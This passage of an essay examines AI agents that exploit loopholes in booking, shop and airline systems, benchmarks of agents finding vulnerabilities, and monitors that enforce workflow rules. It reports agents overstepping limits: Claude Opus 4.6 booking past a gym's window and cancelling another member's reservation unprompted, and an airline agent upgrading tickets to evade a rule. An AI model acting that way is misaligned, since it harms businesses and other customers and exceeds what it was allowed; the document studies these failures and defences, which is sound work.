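The distinction affects which remedies would help. An agent that understood Bird perfectly would have left the stranger on the list, but the same understanding might have made it more likely to exploit the booking window. ASD advises users to keep agents to low-risk tasks and approve their actions, and it advises businesses to fix the flaws in their services.

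### Repeating the gym case

A single incident could be a fluke, so the security company Aikido built a mock gym website with both flaws and ran OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 on it ten times. The website offered classes up to seven days ahead, but its server didn't enforce the limit. The server also let any member cancel anyone's reservation. TechRepublic reports that the ten conversations contained 1,130 messages and tool calls.

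The agent booked past the seven-day window in nine of the ten runs, five of them after the user's first message. In two runs it also cancelled another member's confirmed reservation before stopping itself. Aikido said that it never prompted the model to exploit a vulnerability.

In one of those two runs, the system automatically gave the cancelled place to the first person on the waitlist. The class was full again with 12 members, so a check of the headcount alone would have found nothing wrong. The model wrote, "I shouldn't have tested that on a real reservation." It also noted that the records were mostly consistent but that one member had lost their spot.

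The experiment makes Bird's account more believable, since the same model did much the same thing without Bird involved, but it is weaker evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary use. According to The Hacker News, all ten opening prompts told the model to examine the site's API or backend, the part of the software that runs on the server. Several also mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for consistent bookings. Aikido published no comparison with a plain request such as "book me into Thursday's class", which might never have led an agent to look at the API.

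Ten runs also leave a lot of statistical uncertainty. If they were independent samples of one situation, standard 95% intervals would run from about 55% to nearly 100% for the rate of booking past the window, and from about 3% to 56% for the rate of cancelling someone else's reservation. Aikido also calculated that, across 16 decision points, the model's most likely choice had an average probability of 96.38%. That suggests the model behaved consistently once it reached a given point, but it doesn't mean the model exploits a flaw 96% of the time.

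Aikido tested only one model on one artificial application, using an April version of OpenClaw. It turned off extended thinking, the reasoning the model can write out before it acts. The researchers expected more reasoning to lead to more refusals. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies would usually reject this kind of behaviour. The experiment didn't test either prediction.

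Oliver Smith, an Aikido researcher, suggested two explanations. A model's safeguards may react too strongly to explicitly harmful requests and too weakly to indirect ones, or the model may lose track of the ethics of a task during a long series of tool calls. The five runs in which the agent exploited the booking window after the first message seem to be slight evidence against the second explanation, although an agent can make many calls before it answers one message.

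Anthropic had seen related behaviour before releasing Opus 4.6, and wrote in the system card that the model could be "overly agentic" when writing code or operating a computer, taking risky actions without asking first. The Hacker News also notes that Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of a set of difficult but harmless requests, compared with 8.50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lower rate is mostly good for users, and it doesn't establish that the model refuses too little when a request leads to harm.

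### Agents that search for flaws

Aikido planted two simple flaws and pointed the agent to the API that contained them. AnonVul, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures how well agents find less obvious flaws in real software when told to look for them.

AnonVul contains 132 business-logic vulnerabilities that developers of open-source software disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers rebuilt each vulnerable application in isolation and changed names and other identifying details so that a model couldn't just recall the published flaw. The agent got a user account, a task and permission to look for logic flaws. A hidden program checked for the specific violation, which in the Graylog example was a user obtaining a working token for somebody else's account.

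Six agents each attempted all 132 flaws twice, once with only the running application and once with the source code as well. Of these 1,584 attempts, 231 succeeded.

| Model | Application only | With source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
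| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |
| All six | 11.11% | 18.06% | 14.58% |

A customer's agent normally has no access to a shop's source code, so the "application only" column is closer to its situation. Even without the code, Opus 4.8 succeeded in about one attempt in five. Together, the six agents found 63 of the 132 flaws at least once.

The results for these six models don't support Schneier's conclusion from the gym case that AIs will find and exploit "any vulnerability in anything", but newer models may be able to exploit more. When the researchers reran ten flaws on which all six agents had failed, they added two stronger models and raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 4 of its 20 attempts. OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, so the experiment doesn't show what that model could find.

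The scores also count only the flaw that the researchers chose for each application, so an agent that found a different, real flaw got no credit.

### Why searches fail

Yang and colleagues read through all 1,353 failed attempts and assigned each one a main cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to infer the business rule | 34.59% | On Gitea, which hosts software projects, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects but never realised that a read-only collaborator shouldn't see an unpublished release |
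| Losing control of the test | 24.24% | On Spree, a shop program, GLM 5.2 kept looking up order numbers it had made up |
| Going in the wrong direction | 22.25% | On Moodle, a teaching platform, GPT-5.4 examined exposed installation files while the flaw concerned access to another group's data |
| Misjudging the result | 14.41% | On UnoPim, which manages product data, MiniMax M2.5 took a page as proof of success although it said "401 Unauthorized" |
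| Not using evidence | 4.51% | On n8n, an automation program, Kimi K2.6 noticed a missing check in the code but never tested it |

Failing to infer the business rule is the most common obstacle for agents, and it also makes loopholes hard for people to find. It accounted for 59.1% of failures by Opus 4.8, the most successful agent.

Most of the flaws in AnonVul that agents found easily were unlike the lamp cycle. Agents' success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher for access-control flaws than for the rest of the benchmark. For flaws involving workflows or callbacks (messages that one system sends another when something happens), it was 11.9 points lower than for the rest. An agent can usually find a missing ownership check by swapping one user's record for another's, whereas a workflow flaw may depend on several steps in the right order. So the overall scores probably overstate how well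 these agents would find loopholes in the strict sense.

Keycloak, a program that manages logins, had a flaw that let someone impersonate a user whose account an administrator had disabled. The agents failed to exploit it in all 12 attempts. They found the feature for exchanging login tokens and, separately, the disabled user, but never combined the two in a single request.

Searching can also destroy the conditions a test needs. On Temporal, software that runs long workflows, GLM 5.2 marked two workspaces as deleted, including the one the target flaw required. This did no real harm, since the researchers had built a disposable copy. An agent exploring a live booking system the same way could delete a customer's reservation, as the gym agent did.

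Recognising the software helped agents. On a set of 20 flaws, restoring product names and versions raised the success rate from 21.25% to 40.83%. Some agents remembered a product's API or earlier security problems. The names could also mislead them, and although 64 failed attempts became successes, 17 successes became failures. The main AnonVul scores may therefore understate the risk to a shop that uses popular software, while an agent has less to remember about a system built for a single gym.

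### When the code accepts every call

*Smart contracts* provide another kind of evidence. These are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer digital money, and anyone can call their public functions. An attacker often takes the money using only calls that the contract accepts. The developers may not have intended this, but there is usually no person who can refuse the transaction.

In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a test built from 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Agents worked on copies of the blockchains, so they stole no real money. Ten models together produced working exploits for 207 of the contracts, just over half.

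The researchers also gave agents 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, and the agents found two flaws. In one contract, a function that was supposed to calculate a customer's reward also increased the customer's balance, because a programmer had forgotten to mark it as read-only. The agent called the function repeatedly and then sold the extra tokens. The lamp cycle also relied on repetition, but each call to the lamp shop did what its programmers intended, while this function did not.

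The success rates of SCONE-bench and AnonVul aren't directly comparable, since the two use different models, flaws and limits. But smart contracts remove the obstacle that caused the most failures in AnonVul, where the agent had to infer who should be allowed to read an unpublished release. With a smart contract, the agent only has to end up with more money than it started with, and it can check its balance after every attempt. The agent can measure its progress on the lamp loophole in the same way, by checking whether its store credit has increased.

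### Looking for a flaw and running into one

Yang and colleagues told agents to find violations, which required recognising them. An agent whose task is only to get a light bulb can commit a violation without recognising it, by ordering the lamp, cancelling it and spending the credit. Many deliberate searches fail because the agent doesn't infer the rule, but the same failure may make accidental violations more likely, because the agent has no reason to stop.

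But an agent with an ordinary goal usually has less reason to explore. If the bulb is cheap and the customer has a card, the agent will probably just pay. A shop therefore can't use a success rate from AnonVul to work out how many of its customers' agents will exploit a loophole. That number depends on how often an agent has a reason to look for another route, how often it then finds one that breaks the policy, and how often it takes that route.

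As an invented example, suppose 1% of sessions give the agent a reason to look for a loophole, it finds one in 5% of those sessions, and it uses half of the loopholes it finds. The agent would then use a loophole in 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00025 of all sessions, or one in 4,000. A shop with 100,000 agent sessions a day would have 25 cases a day. AnonVul provides some evidence about finding flaws, but its agents were told to search. Aikido's experiment is mostly about using a flaw that is easy to find. Neither measures how often ordinary customers give their agents a reason to look.

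The safeguards may also respond differently to the two kinds of agent. OpenAI's safeguards stopped GPT-6 Astra every time Yang and colleagues asked it to look for vulnerabilities, even though they had permission. Opus 4.6 exploited a vulnerability at Aikido's gym in nine runs out of ten without being asked to look for one. The models come from different companies, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is what we would expect if Smith's first explanation is right. A request for a gym class contains little that would trigger a safeguard that looks for hacking requests.

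The airline's service agent, which upgraded tickets so that it could change them, is still the clearest example of an agent that found a combination of permitted steps while trying to help someone. However, it had the airline's written rules, which a customer's agent often wouldn't.

A better test of customers' agents would use a plain request and a shop whose only flaw is a loophole like the lamp cycle. In some runs, the shop would offer a permitted way to get what the customer wants, and in others it would refuse the request. If agents used the loophole much more often after a refusal, businesses would have a good reason to write error messages that explain the rule as well as the failed check. An agent told only "You can't redeem credit because your balance is $0" might try to raise the balance. Adding "Store credit is for purchases you keep" would at least give it a reason not to order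 a lamp it plans to cancel.

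## Stating rules over the whole workflow

A shop can explain its store-credit rule to an agent only if someone has written the rule down. The rule also has to cover ordering, cancelling and redeeming together, because each call already passes its own check. The three ways to write such a rule differ in how much of the trace they use.

### Three kinds of rule

A *state invariant* is a condition that the records must satisfy after every step, such as "stock never falls below zero". It is the simplest kind of workflow invariant, since testing it takes only the current state. If *I*(*s*) equals 1 when state *s* satisfies the condition, a trace obeys the rule when:

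*I*(*s*ᵢ) = 1 for every *i* from 0 to *n*

A *history rule* also uses earlier calls and states. Its verdict on a call can depend on everything up to that point:

*H*(*s*₀, *c*₁, *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ) = 1 for every *i* from 1 to *n*

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule of this kind for the τ-bench shop. An agent may open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer by email, and only if that customer owns the order.

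A *net-effect rule* compares where the workflow began and ended:

*N*(*s*₀, *s*ₙ) = 1

For example, a customer who returns everything should end up with no more money than they started with.

The difference between the first two kinds depends on what the business records. If a reservation stores only its current cabin, the airline needs the history to find out whether the ticket was ever basic economy, unless it adds an "original cabin" field, which makes the current state enough.

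A net-effect rule doesn't check intermediate steps, so it can miss many violations. In Quan and colleagues' tests of two models, 42% and 37% of the rule-breaking runs left the database unchanged, and a net-effect rule over the database would miss all of them.

But sometimes a rule should apply only to the final result, not to the steps in between. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a customer of the simulated airline who wants to move a basic economy booking to a cheaper nonstop flight. The customer must first pay for an upgrade, but the new flight saves more than the upgrade costs. In one run, the agent decided that the upgrade exceeded the customer's budget and transferred the customer to a human. In another, it made both changes and completed the task. In the first run, the agent treated the budget as a state invariant, although the customer cared about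 the net cost.

### Money and credit in the shop

The obvious rule for a shop is that refunds never exceed payments. It catches the double refund from the section on race conditions, where the customer paid $100 for order 1001 and got $200 back.

The rule has to apply to each order separately. Suppose the same customer had also bought a $100 chair and kept it. Their payments would total $200, so a rule about totals would allow the $200 refund.

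Even when applied to each order, the rule permits the lamp cycle, because it covers only money and the shop is losing credit. However many times the customer repeats the cycle, every order has one $100 payment and one $100 refund.

A second rule limits the total credit granted to $10 for each qualifying order that the customer hasn't cancelled. All credit in this shop comes from orders, so the total granted is the balance *h* plus the amount spent *r*. This gives the stricter of the two rules from earlier, *h* + *r* ≤ 10*k*.

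| Step | Refunded / paid on this order | Credit granted | Credit allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a $100 lamp | $0 / $100 | $10 | $10 |
| Cancel it | $100 / $100 | $10 | $0 |

The server could refuse the cancellation that breaks the rule, but the customer was entitled to cancel the lamp order, so it makes more sense for `cancel_order` to withdraw the $10 as well. The rule shows which step makes the records wrong, but the shop still has to choose the remedy.

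### When the customer has already spent the credit

The choice is harder if there is no credit left to withdraw. Suppose a customer orders the lamp, spends the $10 credit on a light bulb and then cancels the lamp. The shop has at least three options.

| Remedy | Net charge to card | Credit balance | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | Bulb |
| Smaller refund | $10 | $0 | Bulb |
| Negative balance | $0 | −$10 | Bulb |
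| Credit only after the return period | $0 | $0 | None |

With a *smaller refund*, the shop returns $90 and settles the matter immediately. However, the customer has paid $10 for a bulb they may have wanted only because it was free, and the shop can't honestly promise a full refund. The shop's rule also has to count the $10 it kept as repayment of the credit. If *p* is the credit repaid in cash, the rule becomes *h* + *r* − *p* ≤ 10*k*, and the customer satisfies it with 0 + 10 − 10 = 0.

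With a *negative balance*, the customer still gets the full refund but owes $10 of credit, which the shop takes from their next reward. The stricter rule holds, since −10 + 10 = 0, but the looser rule, *r* ≤ 10*k*, still reports a violation because it ignores the debt. Three of the cashback programmes that Rashid and Rath studied use this remedy. It works well for customers who come back, but one who never returns keeps the bulb, and an agent that could open new accounts might collect one bulb from each.

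The shop could also *grant the credit only after the return period*. The customer then has nothing to spend until the order is final, so repeating the cycle gains nothing. But honest customers might wait 30 days for their $10, and the shop would still need one of the other remedies if it accepted a late return, for example because the lamp turned out to be faulty.

For a $10 reward, I expect a negative balance to annoy the fewest people. A delay seems more sensible for a $200 reward, which is worth opening a new account to get.

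### Changing flights at the airline

The airline has the same kind of problem with basic economy tickets. The simplest rule refuses to change a ticket's flights if its current cabin is basic economy. This blocks a direct change, but if the agent first upgrades the ticket to economy, the rule allows the change.

A history rule could be "never change flights on a ticket that was once basic economy". If call *c*ᵢ changes the flights on a ticket, that ticket must not have been basic economy in any of states *s*₀ to *s*ᵢ₋₁.

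A net-effect rule could be "no ticket may end in basic economy with flights other than those originally booked". Here *s*₀ is the state just after booking. If the cabin in *s*ₙ is basic economy, the flights in *s*ₙ must match those in *s*₀.

| What the customer does | Present cabin | Once basic economy | Start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a basic economy ticket directly | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
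| Upgrades, changes flights, keeps the economy seat | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Upgrades, changes flights, downgrades | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Buys economy, changes flights, downgrades | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Cancels and books a new ticket | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The history rule stops the upgrade route, but it also stops a customer who paid $50 for an economy seat and kept it. An airline willing to sell flexibility late would lose that sale. The rule would also block the correct solution to the task in *Training Advisors*, which is to upgrade and then change flights.

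The net-effect rule blocks only one of the two versions of the upgrade route, the round trip in which the customer gets the $50 back. It also blocks a customer who bought economy, moved to Sunday and then downgraded. That customer never evaded anything, but they end up with the same $100 ticket on different flights, so an airline that objects to the round trip should probably object to this too. The rule would need an exception for passengers whom the airline itself moves to another flight.

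None of the three rules catches cancelling and rebooking, because each applies to one ticket at a time. The old ticket never changes flights, and the new one has the Sunday flights from the start. To catch it, the airline has to link the two reservations, for example by treating a new booking as a continuation of the old one if the same passenger cancelled the same route in the past week.

That link would need an exception for the first 24 hours, like the broad rule about outcomes discussed earlier. It would also wrongly catch someone who cancelled one trip to Los Angeles and then planned another. An agent could get around it by waiting eight days, or by booking the new ticket before cancelling the old one.

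Rule writers can easily include the history in one rule and forget it in another. The airline rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) base compensation on whether the customer was in business class before any change, so upgrading after a delay doesn't help a customer qualify. The cancellation rule includes a business cabin as one of four grounds for cancelling, but the description doesn't specify when the customer must have had it. If the current cabin counts, the earlier workaround of upgrading to business class and then cancelling would still be allowed.

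### Rules that staff write

The most direct way to get such rules is for people who know the business to write them. Cao suggests four questions to ask about each clause of a policy:

- Scope: does it cover this situation?
- Boundary: does it cover the edge cases?
- Composition: is it clear how it combines with other clauses?
- Assumption: does it rely on something unstated?

Cao found 17 gaps in the airline and shop policies this way before looking at any agent's behaviour. Runs by the three models later confirmed five of them. The other 12 might matter in tasks that the benchmark doesn't include.

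The composition question matters most for loopholes. In the lamp shop, it would lead someone to ask what happens to the credit when a customer cancels, but only if they thought to consider the credit and cancellation clauses together.

Translating a written rule into a formal one can also introduce mistakes. The τ-bench shop sends refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card. But Kamath and colleagues' formal version of this rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so another check has to confirm that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

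Language models make worse mistakes when they write such rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn written policies, including those of the simulated airline and shop, into rules that ordinary code could apply. In one draft, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the tools for authenticating users, until the agent had authenticated the user, so no conversation could start. Structural faults like this affected 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the draft shop rules. Ordinary code could detect them by comparing each rule with the tool descriptions.

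A rule can also seem reasonable and still block normal business. To find such rules, Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations and counted how many calls from successful tasks each rule would have blocked. One draft rule would have blocked 95.9% of them. Replaying conversations is an easy way to catch rules that are too strict, but it can't reveal missing rules.

### Rules mined from prompts and tools

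AgenTest (Quan et al., October 2026) tries to recover the missing rules from what a business already gives its agent. A language model searches the tool definitions for permitted values and required orderings, and searches the system prompt for written policy. It then uses its general knowledge of the business to suggest rules that neither source contains.

To find those unwritten rules, the model examines each tool alone and then all of them together. Besides the combined limits mentioned earlier, it looks for calls that make later calls invalid and for attempts to use something already closed, such as a cancelled phone line. This step seems the most likely to produce the lamp shop's missing rule.

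AgenTest also checks for omissions. It records which passages of the prompt support each rule, and the model rereads every unused passage to see whether it missed a rule. A separate check looks for rules that apply to more tools than they name. For example, a rule about confirming reservation changes should cover changes to baggage as well as flights.

The system then merges duplicate suggestions and drops any that depend on something the agent's environment doesn't define. This removes untestable guesses, but it might also remove a good rule about data the business should record but doesn't, such as which order earned each credit.

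Finally, AgenTest splits each rule into testable cases. For example, the airline's cancellation rule includes this case: *given* a booking made in the last 24 hours, *when* the customer asks to cancel, *then* the agent may cancel it. The rule has four permitted cases, one for each ground for cancelling, and two forbidden ones.

For three simulated businesses (the airline, the shop and a phone company), AgenTest mined 483 rules, kept 369 after merging and checking, and split them into 551 cases. Two of the researchers judged 88.0% of the cases correct, including all of those from the tool definitions, 91.2% of those from prompts and 80.6% of those from general knowledge.

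Of the 66 incorrect cases, 30 had no support in their source, including one that banned post-office-box addresses. Another 19 contradicted the prompt or the tools, and 17 left out a condition. One of those 17 would have let the agent compensate a gold member who hadn't complained.

The researchers could test 504 of the cases. Agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash committed violations in 89 of them, and agents using Qwen-3.8-Flash in 121. Three existing testing methods together found 26 violations with DeepSeek and 49 with Qwen. About half of the violations AgenTest found with DeepSeek, and more than a third with Qwen, were of rules that neither the prompt nor the tools stated. So mining unwritten rules seems worthwhile, even though the model gets more of them wrong.

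The 88.0% figure measures how many of the listed rules are right, so it doesn't account for rules missing from the list. The search for unused passages can't find a rule that isn't in any passage.

The other methods also found 20 violations with DeepSeek and 25 with Qwen that AgenTest missed. Most came from long tasks with several goals, such as booking a flight and asking for compensation in the same conversation. AgenTest had the relevant rules but tested them one at a time, which is a weakness for finding loopholes, since they depend on combinations.

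### Rules borrowed from similar programs

A third approach assumes that a program may have a flaw if it lacks a check that most programs of its kind make. *LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to smart contracts, whose code is often public.

The main example is Euler Finance, a lending service that lost about $197 million in March 2023. Borrowers on such services deposit assets as security for their debts. One of Euler's functions let borrowers give away some of their deposit. It checked that they had enough to give, but not whether the rest still covered their debt. Another lending program checked that the remaining deposit covered the debt before any withdrawal. A donation isn't a withdrawal, but it also reduces the security for the loan.

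LogicScan looks for such differences in several steps:

1. From 817,772 contracts, the researchers kept 43,749 that people had used heavily and for a long time, and sorted them by type.
2. A language model described each public function and listed its checks in a standard format. Ordinary code confirmed that the number of checks matched the source code, and the model had up to four attempts to correct any errors.
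3. For each function in a new contract, the system finds up to five functions with a similar purpose and keeps the checks that most of them share.
4. A stronger model then looks for those checks in the new contract and considers whether a missing one could cause harm.

LogicScan found 66 of the 70 known flaws in 52 contracts that attackers had exploited, and raised 19 false alarms. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 85.2%. A language model working without the comparison found 43 of the flaws and raised 192 false alarms.

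The 85.2% applies only to that set. On 65 projects, LogicScan found 111 of the 134 flaws that auditors had reported and raised 56 false alarms, for an F1 score of 73.7%.

The two sets produced 75 false alarms. In 38 cases, the contract had a different but acceptable design. In 13, another part of the program already checked the required condition, and in 7 the programming language guaranteed it. The remaining 17 had various causes. Being unusual is therefore fairly weak evidence that a program is wrong.

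LogicScan also examines one call at a time, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it misses flaws that build up over several steps. It would probably also miss the lamp loophole because it compares only the checks that come before an action, not the action's effects. `cancel_order` already has the right checks but doesn't withdraw the credit. Most shops also keep their code private, so LogicScan would have fewer programs to compare.

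### Can anyone list every rule?

All of these methods can leave rules out, and there is good evidence that thinking harder isn't enough to fill the gaps. In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tried to write one rule for each of a series of past attacks. Two researchers worked separately for up to eight hours per contract, using public accounts of the attack. They succeeded for 28 attacks and failed for 25, which they blame on limited time and knowledge of the contracts. A shop that has to write its rules before any attack is therefore unlikely to think of them all.

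The rules also vary widely. *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collected 2,181 rules from 63 audited projects. About 62% didn't fit any of the paper's eight general categories, mostly because they applied to only one project.

A business can use a *conservation rule*, which requires that money, stock or entitlements add up whatever calls the customer makes, instead of writing a rule for every sequence. The shop's credit rule catches both of the three-call sequences described earlier and the full lamp cycle, without anyone having to list them.

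A rule over the whole workflow can even cover calls added after the owner wrote it. Suppose the rule is that an account with credit must also have an order, and the shop later adds `gift_credit`, which sends credit to a friend. A customer orders a lamp, gives the $10 credit to a friend and cancels the order. The customer has no credit and no order, so their account satisfies the rule. The friend's account breaks it because it has credit but no order, and would break it even if the customer had kept the lamp.

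Applying the rule to the whole shop solves this. If other customers have 100 qualifying orders, the credit granted should total $1,000. The lamp raises both sides to $1,010, and the gift changes neither. The cancellation then reduces the allowed total to $1,000 but leaves $1,010 of credit. The owner never considered gifts, but the $10 discrepancy still appears. (Staff who hand out credit as an apology would have to record it separately.)

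General limits can also block attacks that nobody has understood. Chen, Liu and colleagues set limits for 23 common types of rule using each contract's past transactions. The best single type blocked 18 of 27 attacks, and a combination blocked 23. A shop could similarly notice that customers almost never cancel five orders in an afternoon. But such a rule only detects unusual behaviour, and it would have to change once honest agents started shopping differently from people.

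A more basic limit of conservation rules is that they only cover what the business counts. In the airline's round trip, the customer pays $100 and ends up with one $100 seat, so the money and the seats add up. But the customer paid nothing for the right to change flights, which the airline doesn't record as something it sells. Consent and identity can't be totaled either, so they need history rules.

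Evidence from smart contracts suggests that conservation rules are useful but far from sufficient. Bobadilla and colleagues classed 6 of their 28 rules as rules about balances and supply. Two others stopped people from claiming a reward or withdrawing a deposit twice, which a rule about entitlements might also have caught. The largest category, with eight rules, covered prices and exchange rates, which probably matter less to an ordinary shop.

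Adding more rules can also block legitimate calls. Bobadilla and colleagues replayed 108,637 past transactions with their rules in place, and 98.3% went through unchanged. But two busy contracts supplied about 93% of the transactions, and roughly 19% of the rest changed. Some of those were earlier attacks or misuse, but of the 1,526 changed transactions overall, 969 involved contracts whose new rule was too strict. In one case, the rule would have blocked 88 of 93 past calls, all from a program doing routine maintenance.

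## Checking each call against the history

A rule about a whole workflow stops nothing until some program applies it to calls as they arrive. A *monitor* does this in four steps:

1. It keeps the trace so far.
2. When an agent proposes a call, it adds the call to a copy of the trace.
3. It tests the rules on the longer trace.
4. If every rule holds, it lets the call through and records the result. Otherwise, it blocks the call and keeps the old trace.

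The monitor rarely has to store the full history. For the lamp shop's looser rule, *r* ≤ 10*k*, it needs two numbers per customer: *k*, the large orders placed and not cancelled, and *r*, the credit spent. It can let a customer redeem *a* dollars if *r* + *a* ≤ 10*k*, and cancel a large order if *r* ≤ 10(*k* − 1).

The monitor therefore blocks the $50 redemption in the lamp cycle but allows it for a customer who kept five lamps. If a customer spends the $10 credit from their only order and then cancels, the monitor blocks the cancellation, which is unfair because the customer was entitled to cancel. A better monitor would allow the cancellation and apply one of the remedies described earlier, such as a smaller refund.

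### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that can only watch a program and halt it when it is about to break a rule. One example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state and moves to a "file read" state when the program reads a file. In the second state, it allows everything except sending. To enforce this rule, the monitor has to remember only whether the program has read a file.

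Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- The verdict depends on one trace alone, without comparing it to other possible traces.
- Once a trace has broken the rule, later steps can't repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call these rules *safety properties*, which require that nothing bad ever happens. Basin (2012) notes that rules granting access based on past actions are safety properties. The lamp shop's rule is also one.

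"Every customer who returns a lamp must eventually get a refund" is not a safety property, because no finite trace can prove a violation. Even after a month without a refund, the money might arrive tomorrow. Adding a deadline of seven business days makes a violation detectable on the eighth. The monitor can then raise an alarm, but halting the agent doesn't issue the refund. To enforce the rule, the monitor would need the power to issue the refund itself. Schneider also points out that this kind of monitor cannot enforce some safety properties.

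A monitor can enforce a safety property by blocking every call, so studies of monitors also need to measure how many tasks the agent still completes.

### Which call breaks the airline's rule

The airline's net-effect rule was that no ticket could end in basic economy with flights other than those originally booked. Here is how that rule and the two alternatives treat the round trip from a Friday ticket to a Sunday one.

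| Proposed call | Ticket if the call succeeds | Present-cabin rule | "Once basic economy" rule | Net-effect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the cabin | Economy, Friday | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Change the flights | Economy, Sunday | Allows | **Blocks** | Allows |
| Downgrade the cabin | Basic economy, Sunday | Allows | Not reached | **Blocks** |

The net-effect rule blocks the third call. The customer keeps the economy seat on Sunday and has paid $50 for it, which is the outcome the rule was meant to allow. To apply the rule, the monitor needs the state that the downgrade would produce. It can calculate this from the call, or the server can make the change provisionally and undo it if it breaks the rule.

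The monitor also can't determine whether the downgrade would be the customer's last call. The customer might upgrade again a minute later and end with a permitted ticket, but they might also stop there, so the monitor has to treat every state as a possible final state.

That does little harm here but could be a problem for other net-effect rules. The customer described earlier had to pay for an upgrade before switching to a cheaper flight. A monitor that tested the customer's net cost after every call could refuse the upgrade, and the customer would miss the saving. One solution is to let the agent submit both calls as a single unit, so the monitor tests only the combined result.

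### How Agent-C checks a call

Kamath and colleagues built a monitor called Agent-C for the τ-bench shop and airline. It checks each call while the model is still producing it, before the call reaches the server.

Its rule language has five basic forms. `Forall` restricts every use of a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one use. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order. For instance, the rule that an agent must look up a customer before opening their order uses `Before`. In ordinary logic, it has this form:

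for every time *t* at which the agent opens an order, there is an earlier time *t*′ < *t* at which it successfully looked up that order's owner

The trace of calls may not show who owns an order, so rules can also include *state queries*. These are read-only functions, supplied by the tools' developers, that fetch a fact from the shop's records.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C runs the queries that the rules require. It then combines the rules, the trace and the proposed call into one logical formula and passes it to Z3, a program that determines whether a formula can be true. Agent-C allows the call if the formula can be true. Otherwise, no possible continuation would satisfy the rules, and Agent-C discards the call.

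Possible continuations matter for `After` rules. If an agent must close every file it opens, opening one isn't yet a violation, because the agent can still close it. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and tests the rules again. If a file is still open, the session ends in an error state. "Eventually" therefore means "before the session ends", although Agent-C can't make the model close the file.

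After discarding a call, Agent-C has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, whose internal probabilities are available, Agent-C can back up to the start of the call and make the same mistake less likely. Commercial models don't expose enough of these probabilities, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. With the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, backing up wasted about 18 output tokens (short pieces of text) per request in the shop, compared with 257 for prompting again. If repeated attempts fail, Agent-C adds an error message that the model reads on its next turn.

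### A refund to another account

In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, a simulated customer called Mia Garcia returns an order bought with a credit card and asks for the refund to go to PayPal, although the shop refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. She is told to complain if the agent refuses and not to accept a transfer to a human.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its prompt but tried to send the money to PayPal. Agent-C used a state query to compare the PayPal account with the order's payment method. It rejected the call because the two differed and the account wasn't a gift card. The agent then refused the request and passed the customer to a human.

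This example demonstrates enforcement well, but it doesn't demonstrate catching a loophole. The refund is wrong whatever calls came before it, and the shop's own return function could make the same comparison. The rule about looking up customers first makes better use of the call history.

### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on ordinary tasks and on 34 tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. Across both sets, conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Their summary also reports that task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, but their detailed results for ordinary tasks show a smaller improvement.

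| Model | Tasks | Conformance, without → with Agent-C | Success, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop (115) | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline (50) | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Shop (115) | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline (50) | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

Weighted by the number of tasks, these success rates rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The summary's higher figures don't follow from these rates, but both sets show a gain of a few points. Blocking calls helps an agent succeed partly because a run counts as a success only if the agent also followed the rules, so steering it away from a violation can turn a failed run into a successful one.

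Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two other guardrails, using open-weight models. AgentSpec applies rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call against the written policy. These are the results for ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B, the largest model in this comparison.

| Guardrail | Shop: conformance | Shop: success | Airline: conformance | Airline: success |
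|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
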